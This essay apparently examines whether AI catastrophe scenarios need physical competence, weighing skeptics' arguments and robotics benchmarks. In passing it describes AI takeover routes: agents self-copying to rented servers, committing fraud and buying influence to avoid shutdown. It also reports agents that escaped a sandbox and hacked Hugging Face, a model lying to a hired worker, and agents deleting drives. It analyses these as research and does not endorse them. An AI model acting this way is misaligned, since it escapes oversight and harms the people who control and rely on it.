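# How Much Physical Competence AI Catastrophe Scenarios Require

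## The argument that AI without physical understanding cannot cause catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a disaster of national or global scale in which artificial intelligence plays a necessary part. Researchers have proposed scenarios ranging from an engineered pandemic to a future in which people no longer decide where their civilisation is going. Language models, the AI systems at the centre of the debate, learn largely from text. Some critics reject many of the scenarios because they believe these models do not understand the physical world, such as how a glass breaks or how hard a hand can grip an egg. On this view, a model might describe a catastrophe in detail and still have no way to cause one.

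People die of physical causes, and something or someone has to bring those causes about, so the objection is intuitively appealing. But scenarios differ widely in how much physical work they involve and who does it, so the objection could be right about some and wrong about others.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, that learns to predict which piece of text comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first show the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its units when it makes mistakes. They then refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Despite the name,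 some language models handle more than text. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, also takes in images and audio. The critics' complaint is therefore about what these systems can predict about a glass, not just whether they have ever been shown a picture of one.

A model on its own only produces output. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in observations, makes decisions and acts to meet an objective. Developers usually build one by wrapping a language model in software that reads the model's output, carries out the step it names (a web search, a command, an email) and feeds the result back so the model can produce the next step. This loop can run for a long time with little human oversight. Most of this activity takes place on computers, and although a robot arm could be one of the tools, an agent doesn't need one.

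*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes mounting incidents with agents and notes that an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same model running as a chatbot. A model's behavior in a chat window is therefore a poor guide to the risk, so from here on "language model" includes the agents that developers build on one. This usage is also fair to the critics, because the software around a model does not supply an understanding of objects that the model lacks.

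### What a world model is

The idea behind "physical understanding" goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the world and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer can predict the next two seconds, including the splash, and can also tell immediately what would happen if the pool were empty.

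AI researchers call the machine version a world model. Chu and colleagues give the core of it: from a current state and an action, the model predicts the next state. In notation, it estimates

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$ given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. An agent that plans ahead has to chain such predictions, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next, and errors can pile up. Chu and colleagues therefore ask more of a model before they count it as a usable simulator. Its predictions must hold up over many steps, they must change in the right direction when the action changes, and they must obey the rules of whatever domain the model covers.

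That definition doesn't specify what the states describe, and people use the term differently. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on the term and defines it only for the physical world. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, observes that most people who use the phrase have physics in mind. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines world models as lasting, updatable "internal representations of some set of entities within some slice of the world". Taken literally, that slice could be a chessboard or a company's accounts, though Marcus adds that he means something close to a physics engine (software that simulates how objects move and collide). Below, "world model" means the general idea, and "physical world model" means one that makes predictions about objects, forces and bodies.

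The distinction matters because a world model can represent software instead of the physical world. In the worked example from *Debugging code world models* (2026), the state is the current value of each variable in a program and the action is the line that runs next. The program adds one to whatever number it receives. Given the number 3, a correct model predicts that $x$ will be 3, then that $y$ will be 4, then that the program will return 4. Anyone can check the prediction by running the program. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model that Meta trained on this kind of data, including line-by-line records of what more than 120 million small Python functions did to their variables. The team's view was that a programmer has to know what code does as well as what it looks like. The resulting model has at least a partial world model of software, so Worden's claim that today's language models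 have no world model needs to be limited to physical world models.

People are hard to predict, partly because they react to predictions about themselves. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a small language model that takes a social setting, a profile of the person acting, the conversation so far and a possible next action. It returns several groups of likely responses from the other parties, each with a probability. Worden says that theories of human behaviour have fuzzy limits and seldom predict the way theories of nature do. The Shanghai team would apply the term "world model" to a small organisation with clear rules but not to a whole nation. That seems right for forecasting elections or wars. It matters less for fraud, where the sender has to guess how one person will answer one email, and a wrong guess does the sender little harm.

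Physical objects bring contact, friction, gravity and wear. Written records keep their meaning for decades, the Shanghai team point out, whereas a physical system goes on changing, and its rarest and most dangerous failures may never turn up in any training data. Skill in one of these domains does not carry over automatically to another. According to *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025), models that predict well how a physical system will evolve still struggle to predict what people in it will choose to do. There is no obvious reason why the gap couldn't run the other way, with a system that is good at programs and passable at people but hopeless with a spilled drink. (Chu and colleagues also set apart a scientific domain, covering things like molecules and weather, where the mechanisms have to come from experiment. It sits awkwardly between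 book knowledge and handling objects, and biological weapons fall largely within it.)

### Threat models and endpoints

"Threat model" is a computer security term for a description of who or what could cause a harm, the abilities required, and the steps involved. Published lists group AI threat models differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind researchers (2025), uses four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), also uses four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs". Three families are enough for the question of physical competence. Plain accidents are not a separate family, partly because the DeepMind researchers think severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment, and partly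 because some accidents lead to threats in the other families. For example, a model that leaks to criminals becomes a case of misuse.

In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo carried bags of a toxic liquid onto the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. In a misuse scenario today, a similar group would use a language model to help with the chemistry its members could not manage alone.

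In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend and gain power that people cannot take back. For example, a company's agents might copy themselves onto rented computers elsewhere, earn money by fraud, and spend it on hired help and political influence until nobody can switch them off. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the view that misaligned AI poses catastrophic risks, and describes the systems involved as future, generally intelligent "(robotic)" agents. As the brackets suggest, even people who take the risk seriously do not always make clear whether their argument requires AI to have a body.

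Structural change can happen without anyone acting maliciously or any AI system disobeying. Firms and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI systems because it is cheaper and because their rivals are doing it. After some decades, people still have formal authority but no practical way to use it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this family systemic risk and include power concentration and mass unemployment among their examples. They also warn that the families overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many did not fit a single category.

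Scenarios differ in where they end as well as in how they begin. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual preprint, separate several outcomes that public debate tends to run together. Adapted to the question here, there are three endpoints:

- Mass harm is death or destruction on a very large scale, after which the survivors can in principle recover. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. Mass harm as used here has no exact threshold.
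- Permanent loss of human control means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost for good any realistic way to change the direction of their civilisation.
- Extinction means that no human being is left alive. A disaster that killed billions would still fall short of it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also list a collapse of civilisation after which survivors can never rebuild. This scenario raises much the same question about means as mass harm does, and anyone proposing it must also explain why recovery fails.

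Evidence that AI could reach one endpoint, such as shutting down a continent's power supply, does not establish that it could reach another, such as killing everyone. Likewise, critics who make a convincing case that AI could not kill everyone have not ruled out the power cut. The families also do not correspond one-to-one with the endpoints. A takeover could in principle happen without a single death, and misuse could cause mass harm while people remain in charge.

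### The argument and its weak point

Set out step by step, the skeptical argument is short:

1. Language models lack a physical world model.
2. Catastrophe requires physical competence in the AI.
3. Therefore, language models cannot cause catastrophe.

The first two lines are connected by an unstated assumption that a system without a physical world model cannot be physically competent. This is very plausible for controlling a hand but less obvious for explaining why an experiment failed. This section grants the assumption for the sake of argument.

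The bigger problem is that line 2, "Catastrophe requires physical competence", doesn't specify whether it covers every catastrophe, typical ones, or the ones in films. Line 3 uses "cannot" and makes no exceptions, so the argument is valid only if line 2 means that every scenario ending in catastrophe requires physical competence in the AI. A single exception would leave the conclusion without support. Similarly, someone who cannot drive can still cause a car crash by cutting the brake lines or grabbing the driver's arm.

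Most scenarios also include several routes to the same endpoint. A scenario requires physical competence only if every route does. Showing that no language model could run a robot army rules out one route to a takeover, but a takeover remains possible if any other route works.

Line 2 also asserts that the physical competence must be "in the AI", which is a much stronger claim than the truism that killing people takes physical events. A nerve gas attack involves physical work, but people can do that work. In Tokyo, five men did the last part of it by carrying bags onto trains, and they would have done the same if their chemistry adviser had been a chatbot.

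A critic might reply that in such a case the men caused the deaths and the AI did not. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who bears primary responsibility, and for misuse they assign it to the human. But if "cause" means bearing primary responsibility, line 3 is true of misuse by definition and is no longer reassuring. A government deciding whether to restrict a model wants to know whether the attack would have happened without it. So an AI should count as causing a catastrophe if, without its contribution, the catastrophe would not have happened or would have been much less likely.

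Critics can instead make the narrower claim that language models cannot cause extinction. This requires line 2 to hold only for scenarios that end in extinction, where it is probably a good deal easier to defend than for mass harm. The narrower claim could be right, but proving it would not prove that language models cannot cause catastrophe.

A counterexample to line 2 would remove one general reason for thinking catastrophe impossible. It would not show that a catastrophe is likely, or even that a present-day language model could cause one. Models make errors, people notice attacks, and safeguards sometimes work, so each scenario would still have to be assessed separately.

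Worden asserts line 1 outright, arguing that language models hold patterns of words and no facts. How well they predict physical events is an empirical question, and the answer may change as developers train on more video and robot data. The discussion below assumes line 1 for the sake of argument and mainly tests line 2. The assumption covers objects, forces and bodies, but not software or people, since a system can lack a physical world model and still predict what a program will do or how someone will answer a message.

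## Which catastrophe scenarios the skeptics reject, and on what grounds

The argument above is a composite, and the people best known for arguments like it disagree with one another. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, which builds world models. Melanie Mitchell studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Gary Marcus is the cognitive scientist whose definition of world models Worden quoted. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist, and Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Of the five, only LeCun clearly treats the lack of a physical world model as a reason to dismiss a scenario, and he has several other reasons.

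### Motives and safe engineering

In June 2023 LeCun and Mitchell spoke against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates in Toronto. A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had reported that LeCun considered such a threat "preposterously ridiculous". He explained his reasons most clearly in the interviews that Griffiths (2023) recorded with all four debaters before the event.

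LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and that people struggle to imagine the solution because nobody has yet invented the machine. He said superhuman AI would not simply emerge, because engineers would have to build it deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than people and running them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where someone can always turn the program off. If they found they couldn't make it safe, they would stop, as governments and companies stopped work on nuclear-powered cars and rockets. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to rule. He argued that humans and chimpanzees care about dominance because they, unlike orangutans, evolved in hierarchies, and that engineers can leave that drive out of machines.

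LeCun's reasons for rejecting a takeover by superhuman AI concern future systems that would presumably understand physics very well. They don't depend on what AI knows about the physical world, so refuting everything he says about language models would not refute them.

Mitchell's main reason was similar. She said current systems have no desires or agency of their own. As an example of how the press exaggerates them, she cited reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep programs out) and lied to him about why. According to Mitchell, a person had suggested the hiring site and typed in every step, and the model could not access the web.

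The debaters on the other side, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, thought an AI could be dangerous without a drive to dominate. Bengio argued that staying in operation and controlling one's surroundings are useful for almost any goal, so a system could come to resist people while pursuing an ordinary task. Tegmark compared this to humans wiping out species as a by-product of clearing rainforest for money. He also doubted that developers would hold back, because commercial pressure had already led them to connect AI to the internet and teach it to write code.

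Bengio and LeCun responded differently to an incident in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports that OpenAI said two of its advanced models had escaped a sandbox during an evaluation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio called it a wake-up call. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, also put the responsibility on the organisation that built the agents and failed to contain them.

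LeCun may well be right about the cause. But in 2023 his case for safety relied partly on developers keeping early systems in sandboxes, and in 2026 he was describing developers who had failed to. His defence is also compatible with Bengio's argument, which was about AI causing harm while pursuing goals that people gave it. Nor did LeCun say that the agents were incapable of the attack, which they carried out even if they lacked a world model.

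### Human-level intelligence and the ability to do harm

LeCun's second argument is about what language models can't do. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked him whether we should fear that AIs will "soon grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us", and he called this "complete B.S." (reproduced in Mind Matters). According to the same interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he thinks a house cat has four things that a language model lacks: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning.

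TechSpot describes the question as whether AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity. Without the word "soon", the answer sounds permanent. TechSpot also notes that LeCun accepts the idea of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) and denies only that language models will lead to it.

In April 2026, LeCun used almost the same phrase about a different claim. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He also said that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". But he warned that almost none of the agents companies are now building can predict the outcome of their actions, and that producing actions that way "might be dangerous".

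In this lecture, LeCun treated the defect that is supposed to make language models safe as a reason to worry about them. He had already told Griffiths in 2023 that current language models are "intrinsically unsafe". In June 2026 the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, that he had made the same charge and cited coding agents that had wiped hard drives by mistake.

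These statements are consistent if LeCun means that language models could cause accidents but not seize power, since an agent can delete a drive without being clever. On that reading, he does not rule out every catastrophe from language models, because the harm from an accident depends on what people have connected the agent to. He did not say at Brown how bad such an accident could be.

He came closest to the unqualified view at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes him questioning whether language models are even capable of endangering humanity. The words it quotes say something narrower: that these models are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. To get from there to "cannot endanger humanity", one has to add that only something with human-like intelligence could do it. LeCun's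 own remarks about bad actors and unpredictable agents make that hard to accept, at least for endpoints short of extinction. (His more recent complaint, in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), is that the head of the AI company Anthropic hypes dangers so that governments will outlaw freely downloadable models. This is a claim about the motives of people who warn, and it could be true whether or not the warnings are.)

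Marcus's position shows how independent the two claims can be. At an event covered by Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that language models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, and that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers cannot reliably make them behave as intended. In 2023 he was not very worried about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete", as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him. He was postponing the concern, for a reason unrelated to world models.

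In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus worried about what he called "Mediocre AI", unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that companies give access to the world. His example was a startup that had raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. He also accepts that misuse is a risk. James (2024), in *Ai risk doesn't equal AGI risk*, summarises the cases in Marcus's essay as criminals collecting personal information and terrorists producing propaganda. These are serious harms but well short of mass death, and they don't settle whether Marcus expects misuse on a catastrophic scale. He remains worried despite his doubts about the technology, and in *LLMs*, Marcus (2025) calls the models dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous.

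In an older essay, Brooks rejected the idea that AI will keep improving by rewriting its own code. His evidence was that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That observation about the software of the time no longer holds. LeCun, also a skeptic, now names coding as something language models do well. Self-improvement could still stall for other reasons.

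### Bad actors and resilient societies

LeCun and Mitchell both take misuse more seriously than a takeover. Griffiths asked LeCun whether AI could help people who want to do horrible things. LeCun replied, "Yeah, sure, that's a danger", but said the danger was as old as technology. He expected defenders to win because they are more numerous and better funded, and so will have more powerful AI. His example was social media companies using AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

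The example favours his case because a platform sees every post and can delete one after it appears. A defender cannot delete a released pathogen, and having more computing power than the attacker may not help much once people are ill. So his argument is stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others.

Mitchell called the bad-actor scenario "the only plausible one", but doubted that AI gives people a new way to destroy humanity. Any attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology, and she thought this complexity makes societies resilient as well as fragile. She accepted that AI could spread disinformation, amplify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but denied that any of these harms is existential, which Griffiths had defined as ending civilisation or damaging it beyond recovery.

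Griffiths then asked Mitchell about the structural scenario, a gradual loss of control in which "everything is decided for us but not by us". She rejected this too, arguing that AI will not become capable and autonomous enough to replace everything people do in the near future. Tegmark thought it the most obvious of his three routes to extinction (the others were rogue AI and malicious use) because firms and armies that refuse to delegate to AI will lose to those that delegate. His argument requires AI to take over only the decisions that matter in competition, not every human activity. Mitchell's objection therefore doesn't quite address it, though it would hold if AI stayed too weak to make those decisions well.

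### Physical means

Lee's objection is the most physical of all and has little to do with world models. He is willing to imagine an AI far more intelligent than any person, but he argues that nobody controls the world by intelligence alone, because it also takes "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and a rogue AI would start with none of these. He adds that few if any robots can repair power lines or replace failing servers. He has held some version of this view since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised an essay in which he listed five reasons not to fear a takeover.

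In the discussion below his Understanding AI essay, Lee takes up a scenario by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which AI systems "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". Lee grants the AI a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers, but argues that it would still need factories. A large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the building is for. The AI would also need skilled workers, who would notice that they were building killer robots, and some of them would report it. A remote island has no port or airport, and the shipments would attract attention. Secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee concludes that any non-state actor that tries will "get noticed and stopped".

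"Non-state" is an important limit, because the argument covers an AI that tries to raise a private army but not one that people have already put inside a state's army. Lee acknowledges this, finding it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the discipline to do so.

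His other grounds are about speed. Replying to readers of a second essay, he wrote that a million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it. He also argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered or tacit (know-how that workers couldn't put into words), and that an AI would be a poor persuader because it "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anyone face to face. Readers of Understanding AI replied that architects get skyscrapers right the first time by drawing on past data, and that large organisations constantly fall for phishing emails. Under the first essay, others suggested that an AI could earn money from remote work and hire people, or quietly take over systems whose instructions people already follow. These last replies are the most damaging, since people would do the AI's physical work and it wouldn't need robots.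 Lee has since accepted part of the point. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he puts AI that could survive without people about 50 years away, but says that AI directing willing humans could run a society a decade or more before that.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "postponed" means that the person thinks the scenario possible later or is not worried about it for now.

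| Skeptic | Scenario | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Takeover by future superhuman AI | Rejected | No drive to dominate; engineers will build it to be safe |
| LeCun | Language models becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity | Rejected | No physical world model, memory, reasoning or planning |
| LeCun | Bad actors using AI | Accepted as a danger, but containable | Defenders will have more powerful AI |
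| LeCun | Harm from agents that cannot predict the results of their actions | Accepted, scale unstated | No prediction of outcomes |
| Mitchell | Extinction by rogue AI | Rejected, except that she won't predict the far future | No desires or agency; resilient societies |
| Mitchell | Bad actors using AI | Accepted as harmful, rejected as existential | Resilient societies |
| Mitchell | Gradual loss of human control | Rejected for the near future | AI not capable or autonomous enough |
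| Marcus | Extinction | Postponed | Scenarios not concrete |
| Marcus | Misuse, and harm from unreliable AI in wide use | Accepted | Unreliable models with broad access |
| Brooks | Runaway self-improvement | Rejected | Programs could not understand code (now out of date) |
| Lee | A rogue AI raising its own army | Rejected | No physical resources; slow industry; people would notice |
| Lee | Takeover after people give AI control of weapons and infrastructure | Accepted as plausible | Avoidable if people keep control |
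| Lee | AI that needs no humans | Postponed, median 50 years | Robots are costly and fragile; tacit knowledge |

If the table has no row for a skeptic's view of a scenario, that doesn't mean the skeptic rejected it. Griffiths asked Mitchell about a gradual loss of control but did not ask LeCun. LeCun named no weapon when he answered the question about bad actors. Mitchell discussed gene editing only as a comparison, agreeing that regulation had worked there and could work for AI. Neither considered how much a language model could help a particular group make a biological weapon. Brooks was writing about self-improvement, so we can't infer his view of misuse.

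### Physical ignorance as a sign of a general weakness

Skeptics could make a better argument than the one in the previous section. They could argue that a model's mistakes about the physical world come from a general inability to predict and plan.

In an example from LeCun reported by 鉅亨網, someone says that the car wash is 100 metres away and asks whether to walk there. Many language models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun sees two defects behind such answers. First, the models have no internal simulator. A person about to cross a road imagines stepping out now and imagines waiting a few seconds, whereas a model, in his view, only repeats the way people write about consequences. Second, the models can't plan by searching through sequences of actions. When a model appears to reason step by step, it compares how much different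 passages sound like good plans, not how the world would change if someone carried the plans out.

If he is right, the problem affects much more than handling glasses and eggs. A takeover would require a long series of actions against people who react, and small weaknesses would add up. If a plan has 50 steps that must all work, and each works 95 percent of the time, the plan succeeds with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent. At 99 percent per step, the probability is about 61 percent. This version also repairs line 2 of the original argument by replacing physical competence with long-range planning, which most takeovers plausibly require, with or without robots. It is weaker against misuse, where people can do the planning, and against structural change, which nobody has to plan.

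*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a disagreement between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett about models that recall obscure mathematical theorems but fail shell puzzles requiring very little deduction. Erdil takes these failures as evidence of deep gaps in "agency", while Barnett thinks they are engineering problems that targeted training could solve within years.

LeCun himself makes an exception that poses a difficulty for the argument. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says that the language-model approach excels at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics. In the design 鉅亨網 describes, he would leave code, mathematics and paperwork to language models and use a world model for the physical world. The weakness is therefore not fully general, since it does not extend to programming, the skill that a scenario carried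 out through software would use most. LeCun could reply that code is a special case because anyone can check it afterwards, which isn't possible in a contest with human opponents. That seems right, and it suggests that models may be much better at breaking into a system than at managing what happens once people notice.

The arithmetic also holds only if every mistake is final. An agent sees the result of each step and can usually try again, which changes the odds a great deal. LeCun himself says that a user can retry after a wrong answer, but a robot's wrong movement often can't be undone. Retrying is easy against a locked server but riskier if a failed attempt alerts a defender, so the objection weakens the argument without refuting it. In the Hugging Face breach, agents got through several steps, though against containment that LeCun considers terrible, and holding power against organised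 resistance would be much harder.

The remaining reply is that the weakness of AI systems may be temporary. Bengio told Griffiths in 2023 that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself and that AI systems still lacked some ingredients of intelligence. He was worried because many people were working to supply those ingredients and might need only a few years. LeCun is now one of those people through AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build systems that plan with world models. He expects these systems to be safer than language models because they would simulate each action first and discard any that broke a built-in safety rule. He concedes, however, that engineers could specify the goals badly or that the world model could predict wrongly. If the company succeeds, the argument from weakness will no longer apply to its systems, and LeCun's case against catastrophe will rest on the engineering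 and the missing motive he described in 2023.

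## Knowing about the physical world and being able to act in it

When LeCun calls today's AI systems helpless in the physical world, he could mean that they don't know how it works, that they can't control a body in it, or that they have no body to control. Someone can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a person who phones an engineer about a broken boiler may be physically able to repair it but not know how it works.

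Suppose a man's radiators have gone cold and he rings a heating engineer in another city. She asks him to read the pressure gauge on his boiler, and it is close to zero. She tells him where to find the filling valves and has him open them until the needle reaches 1.5 bar, close them, and restart the boiler. The heat comes back. The engineer solved the problem by instructing an owner who did all the physical work without understanding it.

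The repair took three things, and the two people divided them up:

- Physical knowledge is what someone, or some system, can correctly say or infer about physical processes. The engineer had it.
- Physical skill is the ability to perceive a scene and control a body or tool in real time. The owner used it to find the valves and to stop turning when the needle reached the mark.
- Actuation is having the means to act on matter, whether through machines, robots or cooperating people. The owner had his own hands. The engineer had the owner.

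Knowledge is much easier to convey by phone than skill. If a pipe joint had been leaking, the owner would probably have botched the repair even if the engineer had explained soldering perfectly, because soldering takes practice. But some ways of acting on the physical world require hardly any skill from whoever uses them. If the boiler had an internet connection, the engineer could restart it from her desk, because its controller handles the valves and the flame.

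An AI system in the engineer's place would have the same options. So to show that the system can't do the work, a critic has to show both that it lacks one of the three and that nobody and nothing else could supply the missing part.

### What models know about the physical world

Robot tests can understate what a model knows, since it may know where a cup should go and still drop it. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly separated knowledge from physical skill by giving four recent language models control of a simulated robot and scoring understanding and handling on separate tracks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99 percent on following instructions, such as picking out the block with a certain number. On spatial reasoning, which covers relative positions, sorting and stacking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 82.5 percent, compared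 with 74 percent for the best robot-specific system. The robot-specific systems did better on general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and twisting. They scored between 63 and 66 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5, again the best language model, scored 46.7 percent.

The spatial score probably understates what the models knew. All four got zero on stacking bowls, mainly because the gripper kept failing to catch the rim, so poor motor control counted as bad spatial reasoning. But the models lacked knowledge as well as skill. Huang and colleagues blame most of the manipulation failures on a poor understanding of how objects can be held or used. They also describe a case in which written advice on handling a pot improved the model's grip, so a sentence could fill a gap in knowledge like this one.

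*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arm. The model chose actions such as "drive forward" or "go to this point on the map", and ordinary navigation software ran the motors, so the test demanded judgement about space and people more than motor skill. To pass the butter, the model had to find some packages, work out from a "keep refrigerated" label which one held butter, bring it to someone and wait until they had taken it. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of its trials. Three people who steered the same robot with the same controls, without knowing the tasks in advance, averaged 95 percent.

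Some of the failures were basic. When a trip was too long for a single command, the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the goal, regardless of walls. No model detected that the person it was looking for had moved. Each model had only five attempts per task, and all the models are at least a year old, so the 40 percent is a poor guide to current systems. The result does show that a model can do very well on written exams and still fail to find its way around an office.

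LeCun's deeper complaint is that models learn surface patterns and not the mechanisms behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets circling a sun and trained a small network of the kind that underlies language models to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had never seen. A physicist who understood why the planets moved that way would also know the force on each one, which Newton's law gives as

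$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. So the researchers gave the network some correct forces as further training and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They then used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network was in effect applying. The formulas made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, so the test was passable.

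This is good evidence for part of what LeCun says. A network can predict a physical system extremely well without having learned the law that governs it, and its predictions may fail when the question changes. The result applies only in part to language models, because this network was trained only on coordinates. A language model's training text includes Newton's law and many worked examples, so the model doesn't have to discover the law, though it may apply it badly. Prediction without the law can also be useful. Vafa and colleagues point out that Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately decades before anyone could explain them.

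### What text carries and what it leaves out

People have described how physical things behave for centuries, in textbooks, repair manuals, accident reports and, more recently, online forums. Writing is good at preserving quantities, causes, the order of steps and what to try when a step fails. A model that learns to predict the next reply in a thread about cold radiators has to connect symptoms with faults. The model has never touched a radiator, but an engineer who diagnoses a fault over the phone hasn't touched that particular radiator either.

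*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested how well a model with this kind of knowledge could operate a robot. In 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise had tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, one team with help from an older Claude model and one without. In the repeat, the company's Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, apart from a researcher who plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Claude took under 10 minutes on the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude's help and 361 for the team without it. Claude's program got the robot into position behind the ball but couldn't push the ball back with any control, and the employees' own programs had failed at this too. People could do it with some practice when they steered the robot manually, because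 they saw the ball drift, connected the drift with what they had just done and adjusted the next push.

Text mostly leaves out that loop of acting, seeing the result and correcting, and it mostly leaves out touch as well. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models stack bowls with a real two-armed robot. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. A person would have felt the difference, but the robot could only find out by trying to lift. The stronger models did this consistently, whereas the weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted moves regrasping bowls they already held. Someone could write down the tip to check a grip by lifting, but there are many others like it that nobody has written down. Sensors can make up for some of this. In *Large Multimodal Models for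 Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could use touch sensor readings to correct its movements.

The third omission is timing. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The language models tested produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out its next move. Timing matters less for a fixed arm, which doesn't fall over while it waits.

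Berman and colleagues also tested how much information is lost when a scene is put into words, by replacing the robot's camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the images, which suggests they had trouble reading images. Newer ones did slightly worse, presumably because they could use details in the images that the descriptions left out.

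### Language models in charge of robots

The skeptics' case is strongest when a model has to control a robot directly. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues reported that models controlling a simulated arm in 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of them. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often, but they seldom finished the task.

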